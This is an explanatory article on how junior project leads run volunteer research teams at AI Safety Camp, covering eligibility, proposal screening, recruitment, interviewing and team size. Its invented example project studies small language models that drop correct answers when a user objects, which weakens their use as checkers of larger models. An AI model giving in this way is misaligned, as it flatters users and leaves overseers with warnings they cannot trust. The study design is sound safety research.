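# Junior project leads directing volunteer research teams in AI safety

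## What a junior project lead does, and why AI Safety Camp relies on them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many programmes that train newcomers to the field put them under an established researcher. A few instead let a junior project lead propose a project, choose volunteers and direct them remotely for several months. A junior project lead has done some research, perhaps in a year of a PhD or one training programme, but has no record of supervising other people's research.

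AI Safety Camp, a small non-profit dating from 2018, is the main programme of this kind. *AI Safety Camp*, a list of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a write-up of the first camp from June of that year. The camp now runs once a year, online and part-time, from about mid-January to mid-April, and each small team carries out one project. For the 11th edition, in 2026, its website advertised 27 projects, including a search for rare and dangerous behaviours in AI agents and a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* describes the camp as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program" and requests money for stipends of $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member. When the organisers invited leads in autumn 2025, they had no stipend money and expected that a late grant would cover only participants in low-income countries. Most participants,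 including leads, are therefore unpaid.

### Who decides what

The project lead is the person who proposed the project. Up to the 10th edition the organisers used the title "research lead", which still appears in older posts and among alumni. The lead chooses the question, picks the team, tracks milestones and changes the plan when it fails, which the organisers warn applicants to expect. The lead also does a share of the research. In the 8th and 9th editions the organisers described leads as contributing like everyone else on the team, and they still require active participation. In many academic groups, by contrast, the head reads drafts and leaves the experiments to students.

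How much leading this takes depends on the project. In the 11th edition, one lead ran a writers' circle in which members each drafted an article and commented on the others' drafts. Another, who wanted to give consumers more leverage over AI companies, offered a starting plan and told applicants that the participants would negotiate the actual one. At the other extreme, the lead of a project on methods for testing AI systems for danger advertised for three people on research, three on software, one to get others to adopt the tools, and a "Research Manager" to coordinate the work.

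A team member is a volunteer who joins a project and works on it under its lead. The commitment for 2026 was ten hours a week and a weekly meeting. Team members are often new to AI safety, but some already have work experience. Erik Leklem, who commented on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for the 12th edition, was leaving a US government career in national security when he joined a team.

In the 8th and 9th editions, each team also had a coordinator, who scheduled meetings and checked the team's progress on tasks. The organisers expected this to take little time except on projects with a lot to manage, and the coordinator otherwise did research with the rest of the team. In the 8th edition, the lead could also be the coordinator. The research manager in the 2026 project on testing methods has the same kind of role, but with more work.

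Unlike project leads, mentors usually don't do a project's daily work. They are experienced researchers who advise less experienced ones on their research and professional development. MATS, a selective programme, depends on mentors. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as twelve weeks of full-time research with a mentor from a major lab, on a stipend of $1,250 a week. An AI Safety Camp team gets more time with its lead than a MATS trainee gets with a mentor, but the lead may be running a project for the first time, while the mentor can draw on having seen many projects succeed and fail.

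The organisers screen the proposals and run the programme, but they do not direct the projects. For the 11th edition they divided the projects, with Remmelt Ellen coordinating those to stop or pause AI development and Robert Kralisch coordinating the conceptual and technical research. They are most involved in a project before it has a team. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, from 2024, gives a calendar in which the organisers plan in August, take applications from leads in September and help improve the proposals in October. Under the same calendar, newcomers apply to the teams in November, the leads interview applicants and select their teams in December, and each team works on its project from January.

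The help a lead can expect after that has depended on funding. When the organisers were raising money for the 10th edition, the cheapest version they offered donors cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two people for four months. It covered the minimum needed to start the programme, with no continuous support for teams during their projects. The organisers later confirmed that they had raised barely enough for this version. A lead whose team ran into trouble in February 2025 could ask for help, but the organisers had not budgeted for it.

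### Who may lead a project

The organisers set out the entry requirements for the 11th edition in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, published in 2025. For a research project the applicant needs some previous research experience, and any one of these is enough:

- at least one year of a PhD
- a completed AI safety research programme, such as MATS, an earlier AI Safety Camp, or PIBBSS, a fellowship that draws researchers from other disciplines
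- a research internship at an AI safety organisation

Other research experience can count too. Leads must take an active part in the project and give the camp at least ten hours a week, the same minimum as for team members. They don't need to have published research or supervised anyone. A team member who completes one edition therefore qualifies to lead in the next, and could go from newcomer to the field to directing a team in about a year. Qualifying does not guarantee a place, since the organisers also judge the plan and whether the applicant has the skill, time and commitment to carry it out.

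The rule is stricter for projects that aim to stop harmful AI development. The applicant must already have overseen work in the area, or send a solid plan to recruit and rely on teammates who have. The organisers give the example of a project to help tech workers build collective bargaining power, which requires experience of doing that. They do not explain why the rule is stricter, but a likely reason is that a weak research project mostly wastes the team's time, while a botched campaign also harms people outside the team, in this case workers who could lose their jobs. An applicant who has already overseen such work is no longer a junior lead in the sense used here, while one who qualifies through the recruitment plan relies on the experience of teammates.

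"Junior" describes the minimum for leading a research project, and it fits many leads, but not all. The 2025 invitation also welcomes more senior researchers, provided that leading an online team suits them and their research. Koen Holtman, who led a project on regulating high-risk AI in 2023, had already written papers on keeping AI systems open to correction. Two of the organisers, Linda Linsefors and Ellen, led projects in the same edition, as did Kralisch, who has since become an organiser. Ananthi Al Ramiah, who led Leklem's team on mass movements for safe AI in 2026, had a doctorate. The lead of the YouTube project, whom *AI Safety Camp 11* names as Dr Waku, had already made longer videos on AI safety. The mix may have shifted, since the organisers promised applicants an "experienced" lead for 2023 but dropped the adjective for 2024.

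Because of this spread, a good paper from an AI Safety Camp team does not show that junior leads can produce good papers unless we know that a junior lead ran the project. The spread also affects what the camp's list of projects shows. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) pools the public project lists of AI Safety Camp, MATS, SPAR and Pivotal, and treats each project as evidence of what senior people are pursuing. That is reasonable for programmes built on mentors, but an AI Safety Camp project may equally reflect what a second-year PhD student found interesting and what the organisers were willing to let through.

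The 12th edition is already under way. Larkin's list of 4 November 2026 schedules applications to join teams from 13 to 29 November, and although it doesn't number the edition, the dates fit the 12th. If the calendar follows earlier years, leads are choosing their teams this December, projects start in January 2027, and the next chance to lead one is next autumn. Larkin doesn't give the terms for leads. The requirements above are from the 11th edition, so a future applicant would need to check them against the current call.

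The organisers' published statements about the 12th edition are plans written for donors. On its fundraising page, AI Safety Camp budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, and planned to examine each proposal's research assumptions more rigorously during the application process. On a separate donation page, it tied closer guidance on applicants' core assumptions to funding for future salaries. A tougher check of assumptions would change the lead's position more than the $1,000 would, because an experienced critic would review the plan before any volunteer had signed up.

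### How the programme came to rely on leads

In the camp's early editions, participants came up with the projects themselves. Around 2022, established researchers proposed the projects and mentored the teams. From the 8th edition, in 2023, the organisers took open applications from people who proposed projects they would lead themselves. A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* during the 9th edition, also dated the lead structure to "this camp and the last one". The organisers still ran admissions to the teams in the 8th edition. From the 9th, the leads reviewed the applications, and the organisers stepped in only if a project drew an overwhelming number.

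The organisers gave three reasons for relying on project leads while raising money for the 10th edition. First, leads could help select their own teams. Reading team applications had taken more of the organisers' time than any other part of running the camp, and reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant suited a project with particular needs. A lead usually has a clear idea of whom they want to work with for three months, so the organisers had leads write their own questions and hold their own interviews. Second, mentors were in short supply. With leads in charge, the camp does not compete with other programmes for established researchers' time, and it can look for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers later. Third, the organisers argued that their guidance reaches the team through the lead, because they help the lead think through and scope the project and the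 lead then guides the team through the research.

The point about selection is the most convincing of these. It rests on what the organisers had seen over several years, and it requires only that leads know their own projects. The claim about guidance requires more, namely that advice given to a lead in October still helps a team in February, when the plan may have changed, and that a lead who has taken good advice can also give it. The organisers offered no evidence for either assumption. They also listed low overheads as an advantage, but the saving on venues and flights comes from meeting online, so a camp with mentors could make the same saving.

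AI Safety Camp also relied on project leads because it was short of staff. In mid-2023 the organisers had to freeze a year's worth of salary for three staff. One of them then left, and the other two ran the 9th edition as volunteers. According to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, that edition had 159 participants, the most of any camp so far, and the smallest staff. The previous eight editions had 251 participants in total. Two people could hardly have read every application and overseen every team at that size, so delegating some of this work was close to unavoidable. The lead format probably explains much of the growth, though not all of it, because the organisers also cut the minimum commitment for team members from ten hours a week in the 8th edition to five in the 9th.

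These reasons explain why the format suits the camp's organizers. Someone deciding whether to lead, join or fund a project has other questions. Is the research good, given that the person directing it may never have supervised research before? Does the field gain supervision capacity (the number of newcomers it can guide through real research at one time), or do more people pass through with less guidance each? And do leads get better at managing research over the three months?

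## Writing a project plan and getting it accepted

A project's quality depends partly on a plan that the lead writes before there is a team. Linda Linsefors, who accepted most of the projects in the 9th edition, named this written plan as a key reason inexperienced leads can do the job. A lead has to think up, plan and run a project, which she considered much easier than mentoring people in general.

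AI Safety Camp gives prospective leads a template for the project plan and tells them to write it with a potential team member in mind. If the organisers accept the project, they publish the final version. Volunteers use it to decide where to apply, so the lead has a reason to make it attractive as well as accurate.

### What goes into the proposal

The organisers explain only some of the template's questions, but the mistake each one is meant to prevent is usually clear. The summary must be 50 to 200 words. The organisers sometimes post it with just a link to the full plan, so some volunteers will read nothing else. A lead who can't fit the question, the method and the expected result into 200 words has probably not settled on them yet.

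The longest part of the document starts with the theory of change, an account of how the project's success would reduce risk from advanced AI. Without one, a lead may plan a project that would not reduce risk even if it succeeded. On AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page, the lead of the project on testing methods wrote that easier tools would bring in more experts, more experts would mean better safety tests, and better tests would lead to better decisions and so to less risk. Writing out each step lets a reader look for the weakest one, which here is probably the step from tests to decisions, since an AI company can run a good test and ignore the result.

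Leads also list what they assume about AI or society. Another 2026 project, on markets in permits for large AI training runs, was based on the assumption that overseeing such runs will probably require caps or permits. A volunteer who doubts this can pick a different project. However, the organisers don't ask leads to give evidence for their assumptions.

The plan then sets out the steps, especially the first one. Many first drafts name a topic and a hoped-for result but say little about how to get from one to the other, and a team that starts from such a draft can lose weeks working out what to do first. The backup plan covers what could go wrong and what the team would do then, so that three months of work don't depend on one dataset or one lucky result.

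For the scope, the lead says what the project leaves out and describes its most and least ambitious versions. The usual mistake is to plan only the ambitious version. If three people turn up instead of five, or the code takes twice as long as expected, the team then has to invent a smaller project partway through. Projects at the camp have a fixed end, so the lead must also say what the team will have produced by then, such as a paper, a blog post or a web tool, and how other people will find it. Without this, a team can spend three months reading and discussing without producing anything others can use.

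The section on possible harms covers ways the project could make the world worse. The organisers don't count failure as a harm, so a project whose worst realistic outcome is achieving nothing has no downside risk in this sense. Their examples of real risks are spreading dangerous information and advancing AI capabilities. Leads also acknowledge the people and writing that influenced them. They can use someone else's idea, but they must cite that person.

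Under "team", the lead states the team's size, normally three to five people including the lead, and their own weekly hours. They also list the skills every member needs and any skills the project needs that the lead lacks. Listing the missing skills is the most useful part, because a lead can easily recruit people much like themselves and discover partway through the project that nobody knows statistics. A lead can delegate jobs such as scheduling but remains responsible for them, and has to step in if the person doing them stops.

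In the template, the organisers don't ask what other researchers have already found, what result would show that the idea is wrong, or who will pay for computing. An experienced supervisor would probably raise all of these in a first conversation, and a junior lead should answer them unprompted.

### A worked example

In this invented project, a lead starts with a plan to investigate why small language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and to look for solutions. This is only a topic, so in April nobody could say whether the team had succeeded.

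The lead narrows the project to two questions. When a small model answers correctly and the user wrongly objects, how often does the model change its answer? Does the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its first answer, predict when it will change that answer?

Developers use small, cheap models to check the work of larger ones, but a checker is of little use if it withdraws a correct warning as soon as the larger model disputes it. The plan's theory of change is that if low confidence predicts giving in, developers could send the low-confidence warnings to a person. This assumes that developers will keep using small models as checkers, and that a model under pressure behaves much the same when answering quiz questions as when reviewing code. The lead has no evidence for the second assumption, so the plan includes a test of it.

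The team puts about 400 multiple-choice questions to a model and expects it to get roughly 300 right. After each right answer, the team either objects and proposes a wrong answer or just asks "Are you sure?" The neutral question is a control, because models sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks again, and the team would otherwise count those changes as giving in to the objection. With 300 answers, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the team could detect a large effect but not a small one.

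The 11th edition's project period lasted 14 weeks, from 12 January to 19 April 2026. Four people working ten hours a week each have 560 hours in that time, about the same as one person working full-time. The hours below include meetings.

| Weeks | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read earlier studies, fix the measure, try 20 questions by hand | 80 |
| 3–5 | Prepare the questions and code, run the test on one model | 120 |
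| End of 5 | Decide whether to change course | – |
| 6–9 | Test two more models, add objections from a supposed expert, analyse confidence | 160 |
| 10–11 | Repeat the test on short programs with planted bugs | 80 |
| 12–14 | Check the results, write them up, publish them with the code | 120 |

The minimum version is the test on one model, published as a blog post. It takes the 200 hours of the first five weeks and perhaps 60 more for writing. Two people have 280 hours over the 14 weeks, so they could finish this version if the other half of the team left. If everyone stays but the work runs late, the team drops the test on programs and says in the write-up that the second assumption remains untested.

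The lead writes down the rule for changing course before anyone has seen data. For example, the team could count how many of its 300 right answers the model abandons after an objection and subtract the number it abandons after the neutral question. If the difference is below 15 at the end of week 5, there are too few cases to predict, so the team drops its research question about confidence and spends weeks 6 to 9 on stronger pressure, such as three objections in a row. If the model abandons its answer nearly every time, the team tries milder objections instead. A lead who waits until week 5 to set the threshold will be tempted to choose one that lets the original plan continue.

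The remaining parts of the plan are short. The team needs two people who can write Python and one who knows statistics, which this lead doesn't. AI tools can write much of the code, and the lead of one project in the 11th edition of AI Safety Camp encouraged their use as long as team members tested the results. The lead pays for computing because the camp may not, as it could not reimburse this in the 9th edition. There is a small risk that listing the phrases that best make a checker back down could help someone evade one, so the team would publish the rates and leave out the most effective wordings.

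### How the organisers screen proposals

For the 11th edition of AI Safety Camp, applicants had to send in a draft by 28 September 2025. The organisers guaranteed everyone who met this deadline at least one individual call about the proposal. They gave most of their help as written comments on the document, and warned that the amount would depend on the number of applicants. They also promised to ask previous leads, and up to a handful of other people they trusted, for feedback. Applicants then had three weeks, until 19 October, to revise, and the organisers judged the revised plan rather than the first draft. The 9th and 10th editions had allowed four weeks for revision.

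Judging the revised plan suits junior leads, who may have good ideas but little practice in writing proposals. It also shows the organisers how a future team lead takes criticism. The drawback is that an organiser who has spent weeks improving a plan then has to judge it. The organisers also match each applicant with the organiser whose ideas are closest to the applicant's. That organiser will understand the proposal, but is likely to share its assumptions and so less likely to question them.

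The organisers judge a project's theory of change, its plan, whether a remote team could carry out that plan in three months, its possible harms, and its lead. The only fixed rule they state is about harms. They reject any project they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

The 9th edition had two streams. Remmelt Ellen reviewed projects aimed at restricting the development of uncontrollable AI, and Linsefors reviewed everything else. While raising money for the 10th edition, the organisers reported that they had rejected a third of the proposals in Ellen's stream and a fifth of those in Linsefors's. They had opened 29 projects to applicants, four of them in Ellen's stream. This implies that Ellen rejected about two of six proposals and Linsefors about six of 31.

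Applicants had already had a chance to fix their plans, so selection was less lenient than these rates make it look. The organisers still listed "not being selective enough of projects" among the ways the camp could fail. They explained that, as volunteers, they had had to settle for good enough, and they wanted more time to question leads about the beliefs their plans depended on.

Selection seems to have become stricter since then. On an undated donation page, apparently about the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp reported that Robert Kralisch had evaluated 31 proposals and accepted 19. He rejected 39%, about twice the share that Linsefors rejected from a pool of about the same size. He may have rejected some proposals for lack of room rather than because the plans were weak. Before the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp said it would commit to only 25 projects unless it could pay a third organiser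 to help Kralisch evaluate technical proposals.

### Can a newcomer judge a plan?

In an online discussion during the 9th edition, Linsefors said she required projects to have a reasonable plan, a theory of change that worked under some reasonable and consistent assumptions, and no large risk of harm. She filtered hard only for whether the lead had thought about AI risk and about why the plan could make a difference, and she discussed this with every lead in her stream. Beyond that, she believed in trying everything.

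She acknowledged that if a project only has to seem worth a try, volunteers may waste their time on a bad one. In the 11th edition, that would have meant 140 hours each. The worry has some basis, since a grantmaker who reviewed one edition's projects was excited by only a small fraction of them.

Linsefors replied that participants are adults and the organisers treat them that way. The organisers describe what the camp is like, require each lead to publish enough detail for volunteers to judge the project, and let people decide for themselves. For the 11th edition, they likewise told website visitors to think for themselves about which projects they believed in.

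A newcomer can easily judge some of what matters from a plan, such as the weekly hours, the intended output and the skills required, and can learn more about the lead in the interview. Volunteers with relevant professional experience can judge more. A lawyer, for example, may well understand a litigation plan better than the organisers do.

The research itself is harder to judge. In the invented example, a newcomer might notice that the original idea had no output. Few would notice if the revised plan lacked the neutral question, though without it the results would mean very little. Real plans can also be hard to judge. One project in the 11th edition aimed to test whether the building blocks of a particular governance framework could become a public protocol for AI agents. The lead told applicants that the barrier to entry was low and that contributors would gain expertise in designing such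 protocols. But a volunteer would already need some of that expertise to tell whether the project was likely to work.

Volunteers also probably do not read the plans closely. In the 11th edition, applicants had about three weeks to choose among the 27 projects. They could also apply to all the projects at once with one generic application, which did not require reading any plan. When AI Safety Camp advertised the projects for 2024, a commenter wrote short descriptions for anyone who found it hard to get through them all.

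Volunteers who can't assess a plan will rely on the organisers' decision to accept it. The 11th edition's website encouraged this by stating that every project had a plausible theory of change under some reasonable assumptions. This assurance is weaker than it may appear, because the same page described views ranging from the belief that aligning an AI with a human is not too hard to the belief that keeping fully autonomous AI safe is impossible. Those views can't both be right, so a set of projects that spans them will include some that rest on false assumptions. The organisers deliberately support projects based on different views in case some are wrong, but each volunteer joins only one project, which may be one of those that rest on false assumptions.

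Linsefors had another argument, which does not depend on volunteers' judgement. She thought there was a significant chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to aligning AI, and that people will find new ideas only if they can follow their own instead of having someone above them choose. This is a good reason to accept strange projects but not vague ones, because a lead with an unusual idea can still say what result would count against it.

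Linsefors reported that one participant in the camp's previous edition regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing other things. She also said she regularly met alumni who had found the camp useful. These reports are little evidence of how often people choose badly, since the alumni an organiser keeps meeting are mostly those who stayed in the field.

The informed-choice argument therefore holds for questions of fit and for volunteers who already know the subject. It is weakest for people new to AI safety, whom the camp particularly wants to reach. The organisers could easily help them by publishing each plan with the reviewers' most serious doubt about it.

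The tougher check of assumptions planned for the 12th edition would also protect volunteers who can't check them themselves, although AI Safety Camp presented it to donors mainly as a way to help participants develop better research intuitions. Ellen was already asking for donations in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* in January 2026, about eight months before the organisers would normally take applications from leads.

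It is unclear whether the organisers carried out the tougher check. Going by Larkin's dates, the screening should have ended by mid-November, but no rejection figures or description of the process appear to be public. A higher rejection rate would not prove that the check was tougher, because the organisers might only have had room for fewer projects. It would be better evidence if leads in the 12th edition gave reasons for the assumptions in their plans, where earlier leads had only listed theirs.

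## Recruiting volunteers and deciding how many to take

Once a project plan is public, its lead has a few weeks to recruit a team. For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp published the plans on 1 November 2025, closed applications on 23 November and gave leads until 21 December to choose. Each lead reads the applications, interviews the promising applicants and makes the final choice. Someone who applies to several projects may have interviews with several leads.

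AI Safety Camp reported to donors that its 10th edition drew 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, for 32 projects. That is an average of about 13 per project, though popular projects probably had many more.

The list of skills in the plan is the best starting point for writing application questions. In the 11th edition, the lead of the project on permit markets asked for some comfort with probability, strategic interaction and Python, all of which an applicant can demonstrate. The lead of a project on ranking the preferences of language models named personal initiative and a positive attitude as predictors of success. Both probably matter, but nearly every applicant will claim to have them, so a lead learns more by asking about the last time a group project stalled and what the applicant did next.

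### Why leads choose, and what can go wrong

The organisers handed selection to leads mainly to save reading time and match volunteers to projects better, but applicants seem to have got faster answers too. In the 8th edition, the last in which the organisers chose, AI Safety Camp closed applications on 19 January 2023 and gave itself until 1 March, about six weeks, to answer everyone. For the 9th, it promised every applicant a decision within four weeks of the deadline. Leads also have a strong motive to choose well, since they have to work with the volunteers they pick for three months.

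A lead with good reason to choose carefully may still lack the skill to do so. Someone who has never hired may decide in the first five minutes and spend the rest of the interview confirming the decision. They may also mistake confidence for ability, or take too many people because turning away a keen volunteer feels unkind. Nobody routinely checks the lead's choice. AI Safety Camp told prospective leads for its 9th edition, "Your project is totally in your hands." SPAR, a programme in which mentors direct groups of mentees for three months, also lets mentors choose, but its staff will help screen applicants if a mentor needs it. A lead at AI Safety Camp could get similar help by asking a former lead to read the shortlist.

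Leads can also decide whom to exclude. In the 11th edition, the lead of the project on consumer leverage said it was closed to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." because its goal was to align AI companies with the values of most people. A lead needs volunteers who accept the project's aim, but asking applicants about it would identify them more reliably than a group label, which also excludes people who share the aim.

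### How an inexperienced lead should interview

Psychologists who study hiring recommend structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions about the work and rates each answer on a scale written in advance. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer lets the conversation wander and forms an overall impression.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined decades of research on how well different selection methods predict job performance. They used correlations, where 0 means a method is no guide to performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Structured interviews had the highest average correlation, at .42, while unstructured interviews averaged .19.

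Suppose a lead interviews two random applicants, and that ratings and performance both follow bell curves. If the interviews are structured, ratings correlate with performance at .42, and the applicant with the higher rating will be the better performer about 64% of the time. If they are unstructured, the correlation is .19 and the figure is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Structured interviews therefore help, but a lead who uses them will still pick the weaker performer about one time in three.

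Results also vary widely around the average. In a follow-up for practitioners, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the middle 80% of results for structured interviews between .18 and .66, so a poor structured interview is about as useful as an ordinary chat. They suspect that uneven design explains part of the spread, and found that methods built around a specific job tend to do best. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, had already found, with data on 86,311 people, that the content of the questions matters as well as the structure. An interview that asks every applicant the same ten questions about their hobbies, for example, would be useless despite being structured.

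Other specialists dispute these estimates. Most of the studies test people who already have the job. These people usually vary less than applicants do, which can lower the correlation. Researchers used to make a large upward correction for this, but Sackett's group dropped it wherever they saw no sound basis for it. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the resulting ranking flawed and misleading, because the differences between methods might partly reflect how alike the people in each set of studies were. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to an earlier critique, Sackett's group said they favour a correction when the necessary information is available.

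This dispute makes little difference to a project lead. The older estimates, with the large correction, were .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones, so structured interviews have the higher estimate either way. A more serious problem is that this research is about employees, not part-time volunteers, and Sackett and colleagues could not tell whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced candidates. Still, adding structure takes a lead perhaps an hour of preparation, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is smaller than in ordinary hiring.

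In the invented project on small models that back down when a user objects, the lead needs two people who can write Python and one who knows statistics. The lead could show every applicant 20 replies from a model and ask how they would decide which ones count as backing down. The lead could also ask about a time the applicant found a mistake in their own analysis. Before the first interview, the lead writes down what weak, fair and strong answers would contain, then scores each answer right after hearing it. Live answers are worth the time because an AI model can now draft a good written application.

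The lead should add up the scores before comparing applicants, but shouldn't simply take the top three, who might all be programmers. Reading 13 applications at ten minutes each takes about two hours, and half-hour interviews with six people take another three.

### How many people to take

AI Safety Camp allows teams outside the normal range of three to five people if the size makes sense for the project. After its 10th edition, it listed the members of 27 teams. Fourteen teams were within the normal range, one was smaller and 12 were larger. The larger teams had 110 of the 174 places. The list may leave out volunteers who quit, so some teams may have started larger.

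For each of these team sizes, the table gives the number of pairs of people and, in the last column, an estimate of how many of the lead's ten hours a week remain for research. A team of n people, including the lead, has n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n−1 others and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. The estimate assumes the lead spends an hour on the team meeting, an hour on messages and scheduling, and an hour on each of the other n−1 members, half of it talking one-to-one and half reviewing their work. That adds up to n+1 hours, leaving 9−n for research.

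| People, including the lead | Teams in the 10th edition | Pairs | Lead's weekly hours left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 45 | 1 short |
| 16 | 1 | 120 | 7 short |
| 23 | 1 | 253 | 14 short |

A team of 23 has 253 pairs of people, and each pair can duplicate work or misunderstand each other. This count overstates the problem when a project divides neatly, since most pairs never need to talk. It is most realistic when everyone depends on everyone else, as in a writers' circle where each member comments on all the other drafts. Four people would write 12 sets of comments, and 23 would write 506. If the other 22 deal only with the lead, only 22 pairs need to talk, but every question has to wait for the lead.

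A lead runs out of time quickly. Giving each of 22 members an hour a week would take 24 hours in all. A lead who kept to ten hours a week would have about 22 minutes per member for both the talk and the review. Giving each member an hour every other week would still take 13 hours a week. The lead of the 2026 project on testing methods advertised for eight people, which would make a team of nine and leave the lead no time for research.

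The one-to-one talks are realistic for a small team. Abram Demski, an established researcher on the theory of intelligent agents, led a team of five in the 10th edition. He gave a talk most weeks and also met each of the other four members individually. Two of them coauthored his paper.

The same arithmetic is also a reason to take more people, since each extra member takes up one hour of the lead's week and, after meetings, contributes about eight and a half hours of work. But there are two reasons to stop before the lead has no time left for their own research, even though each addition increases the team's total hours. Newcomers need more than an hour a week at the start, and an hour of the lead's research may be worth several of a beginner's because the lead often understands the question best.

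Volunteers leave, which is a good reason to take an extra person. Suppose each has a one-in-four chance of quitting, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the project needs three members besides the lead. Taking three gives a 42% chance that all of them stay, while taking four gives a 74% chance that at least three stay. A first-time lead who needs three people should therefore probably take four, making a team of five with the lead. Taking many more makes sense only if someone else can share the supervision.

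### What a lead can ask of volunteers

A lead can do little to enforce the ten hours a week that volunteers sign up for, since a volunteer with a job loses no income by leaving. AI Safety Camp's 9th edition had a five-hour minimum and let leads favour applicants who could give more. Choosing those applicants gets more work done, but it gives students an advantage over people with full-time jobs, who may have professional skills that the project lacks.

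Leads should ask in the interview which hours an applicant has free and what could take up those hours before April. One possibility is another project, since the list for the 10th edition shows six people on two teams each. Leads can also reasonably ask volunteers to give warning before they quit and to leave any code and notes in a state that someone else can use. They can't count on help after the final presentations, because the organisers advise participants not to commit at the outset to anything beyond the programme's end.

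AI Safety Camp's organisers hoped that stipends would make volunteers more reliable. When raising money for the 11th edition, they called stipends a "commitment device", something that helps people stick to a decision they might later want to abandon. They also hoped stipends would free young researchers from side jobs, and offered them only to participants who said the money would help their work. Project leads had first priority, followed by team members in low-income countries and then everyone else. In the 10th edition, there was not enough money for the last group.

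A $1,000 stipend for a team member working ten hours a week for 14 weeks comes to about $7 an hour, and $1,500 for a lead comes to just under $11. That could replace a side job in some countries but not in most rich ones, so it makes sense to give team members in low-income countries priority for stipends. A stipend works best at keeping people committed if those who leave early lose some of it, so paying in instalments would do more than a single payment in January.

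There is little evidence that stipends change behaviour. Chris Leong, who led a project on wise AI advisers in the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp, wrote on the camp's fundraising page that the stipend eased money worries and made it easier to focus. Leong also said the weekly meetings several times prompted work that would otherwise have waited a day. Tristan Williams, another former lead, thought it was reasonable to doubt whether stipends made sense, though he wanted donors to pay the organisers. Nobody seems to have compared how often paid and unpaid volunteers quit.

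For the 11th edition, the organisers set aside matched donations for stipends for participants in low-income countries. In the budget for the 12th, Ellen listed salaries, tools and computing but no participant stipends. Without stipends, most leads will have to rely on the weekly meeting, which costs nothing.

### Handing work to a coordinator

A lead who is short of time can recruit a coordinator. In the estimate above, this saves the lead at most about an hour a week, which is enough time for one more team member. A coordinator helps little on a very large team, because most of the lead's time goes to individual talks and reviews that require someone who understands the research.

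Sharing the supervision saves the lead more work. The 16-person team in the 10th edition had two co-leads and two facilitators. If those four had divided the other 12 members equally, each would have supervised three people, as the lead of a four-person team does. The 23-person team's entry names no co-leads or facilitators, though some members may have supervised others without a title.

A lead who delegates is still responsible for the team running well, and AI Safety Camp applies this rule to any task that could hold up the whole project. In the invented project, that includes the code that runs the questions, because the team can't analyse answers until it has collected them. The lead doesn't have to write that code, but needs access to it and should run it at least once early on, in case the person who wrote it leaves.

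## Running the project, and repairing it when it falters

By mid-January the lead has an accepted plan, a team of volunteers and about 14 weeks. In its call for the 9th edition, AI Safety Camp told prospective leads that the organisers were "just there at the start".

Most detailed advice on running research teams comes from people who manage paid, full-time staff. A manager at the AI company Anthropic ran urgent technical projects by clearing the calendar and spending at least six hours a day on organising. Two such days would take more hours than a camp lead has for the project in a week. Employees can also usually answer a question the same day, and they lose a salary if they leave. A camp lead can adopt only the habits that fit into a few hours a week. Nobody seems to have tested these habits on volunteer teams, so a lead should drop any that don't help.

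### The 14 weeks in order

Most of the team will know the project only from the published plan, so the lead should spend much of the first meeting on why the project matters and what would count as finishing it. In a 2026 list of eight principles for the job, a research manager in AI safety advises leaders to be clear about the reasons for a task and flexible about the task itself. People who know the reasons can adapt when the plan fails. This probably matters even more for volunteers, who may be working while the lead is asleep in another time zone. To check that everyone has understood, the lead can ask each member what result would show that the idea is wrong.

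The team also needs a fixed meeting time, someone to run the meeting if the lead is away, and one shared document with the plan, the decisions and each person's current task. The Anthropic manager keeps a document like this for every project so that people who join later can catch up. On a volunteer team, it also helps members who miss a week because of exams.

In weeks 1 and 2 the team should test its riskiest assumption, meaning one that could well be false and would waste the most work if it were. In the invented project on small models that back down when a user objects, the team tries 20 questions by hand and objects to each correct answer, of which there should be about 15. If the model never backs down, the team has an early reason to worry, because a model that backs down 20% of the time has only a 3.5% chance (0.8 to the power of 15) of never doing so in 15 tries.

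A trial this small can't replace the full test in weeks 3 to 5. If the true rate were 5%, the team would see no cases in 15 tries about 46% of the time. But the trial can expose other problems. The plan leaves the programs with planted bugs until weeks 10 and 11, but the team could try five of them by hand in week 2. If the model can't find the bugs, it has no correct warnings to withdraw, and the team needs easier programs.

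The lead keeps the work on course through a weekly meeting. The Anthropic manager recommends at least 30 minutes with everyone on the project. A camp team probably needs an hour, because its members may not talk to each other otherwise. They can write two or three lines in the shared document beforehand, which leaves the meeting for problems and decisions. The lead then compares the work with the plan, counting each task as either finished or unfinished, since a task can be "nearly done" for a month. The manager considers a detailed plan the best way to notice trouble, and says that people running very large projects often become alarmed too late.

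The first-time organisers of a six-week technical bootcamp in Finland, which had 12 participants and was remote for five weeks, reached a similar conclusion. In *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, they describe the stress of reacting to problems as they came up. They thought a proper plan, a task board and structured meetings would have saved them a lot of time. A research team will still face more surprises than a course, because course organisers know in advance what has to happen.

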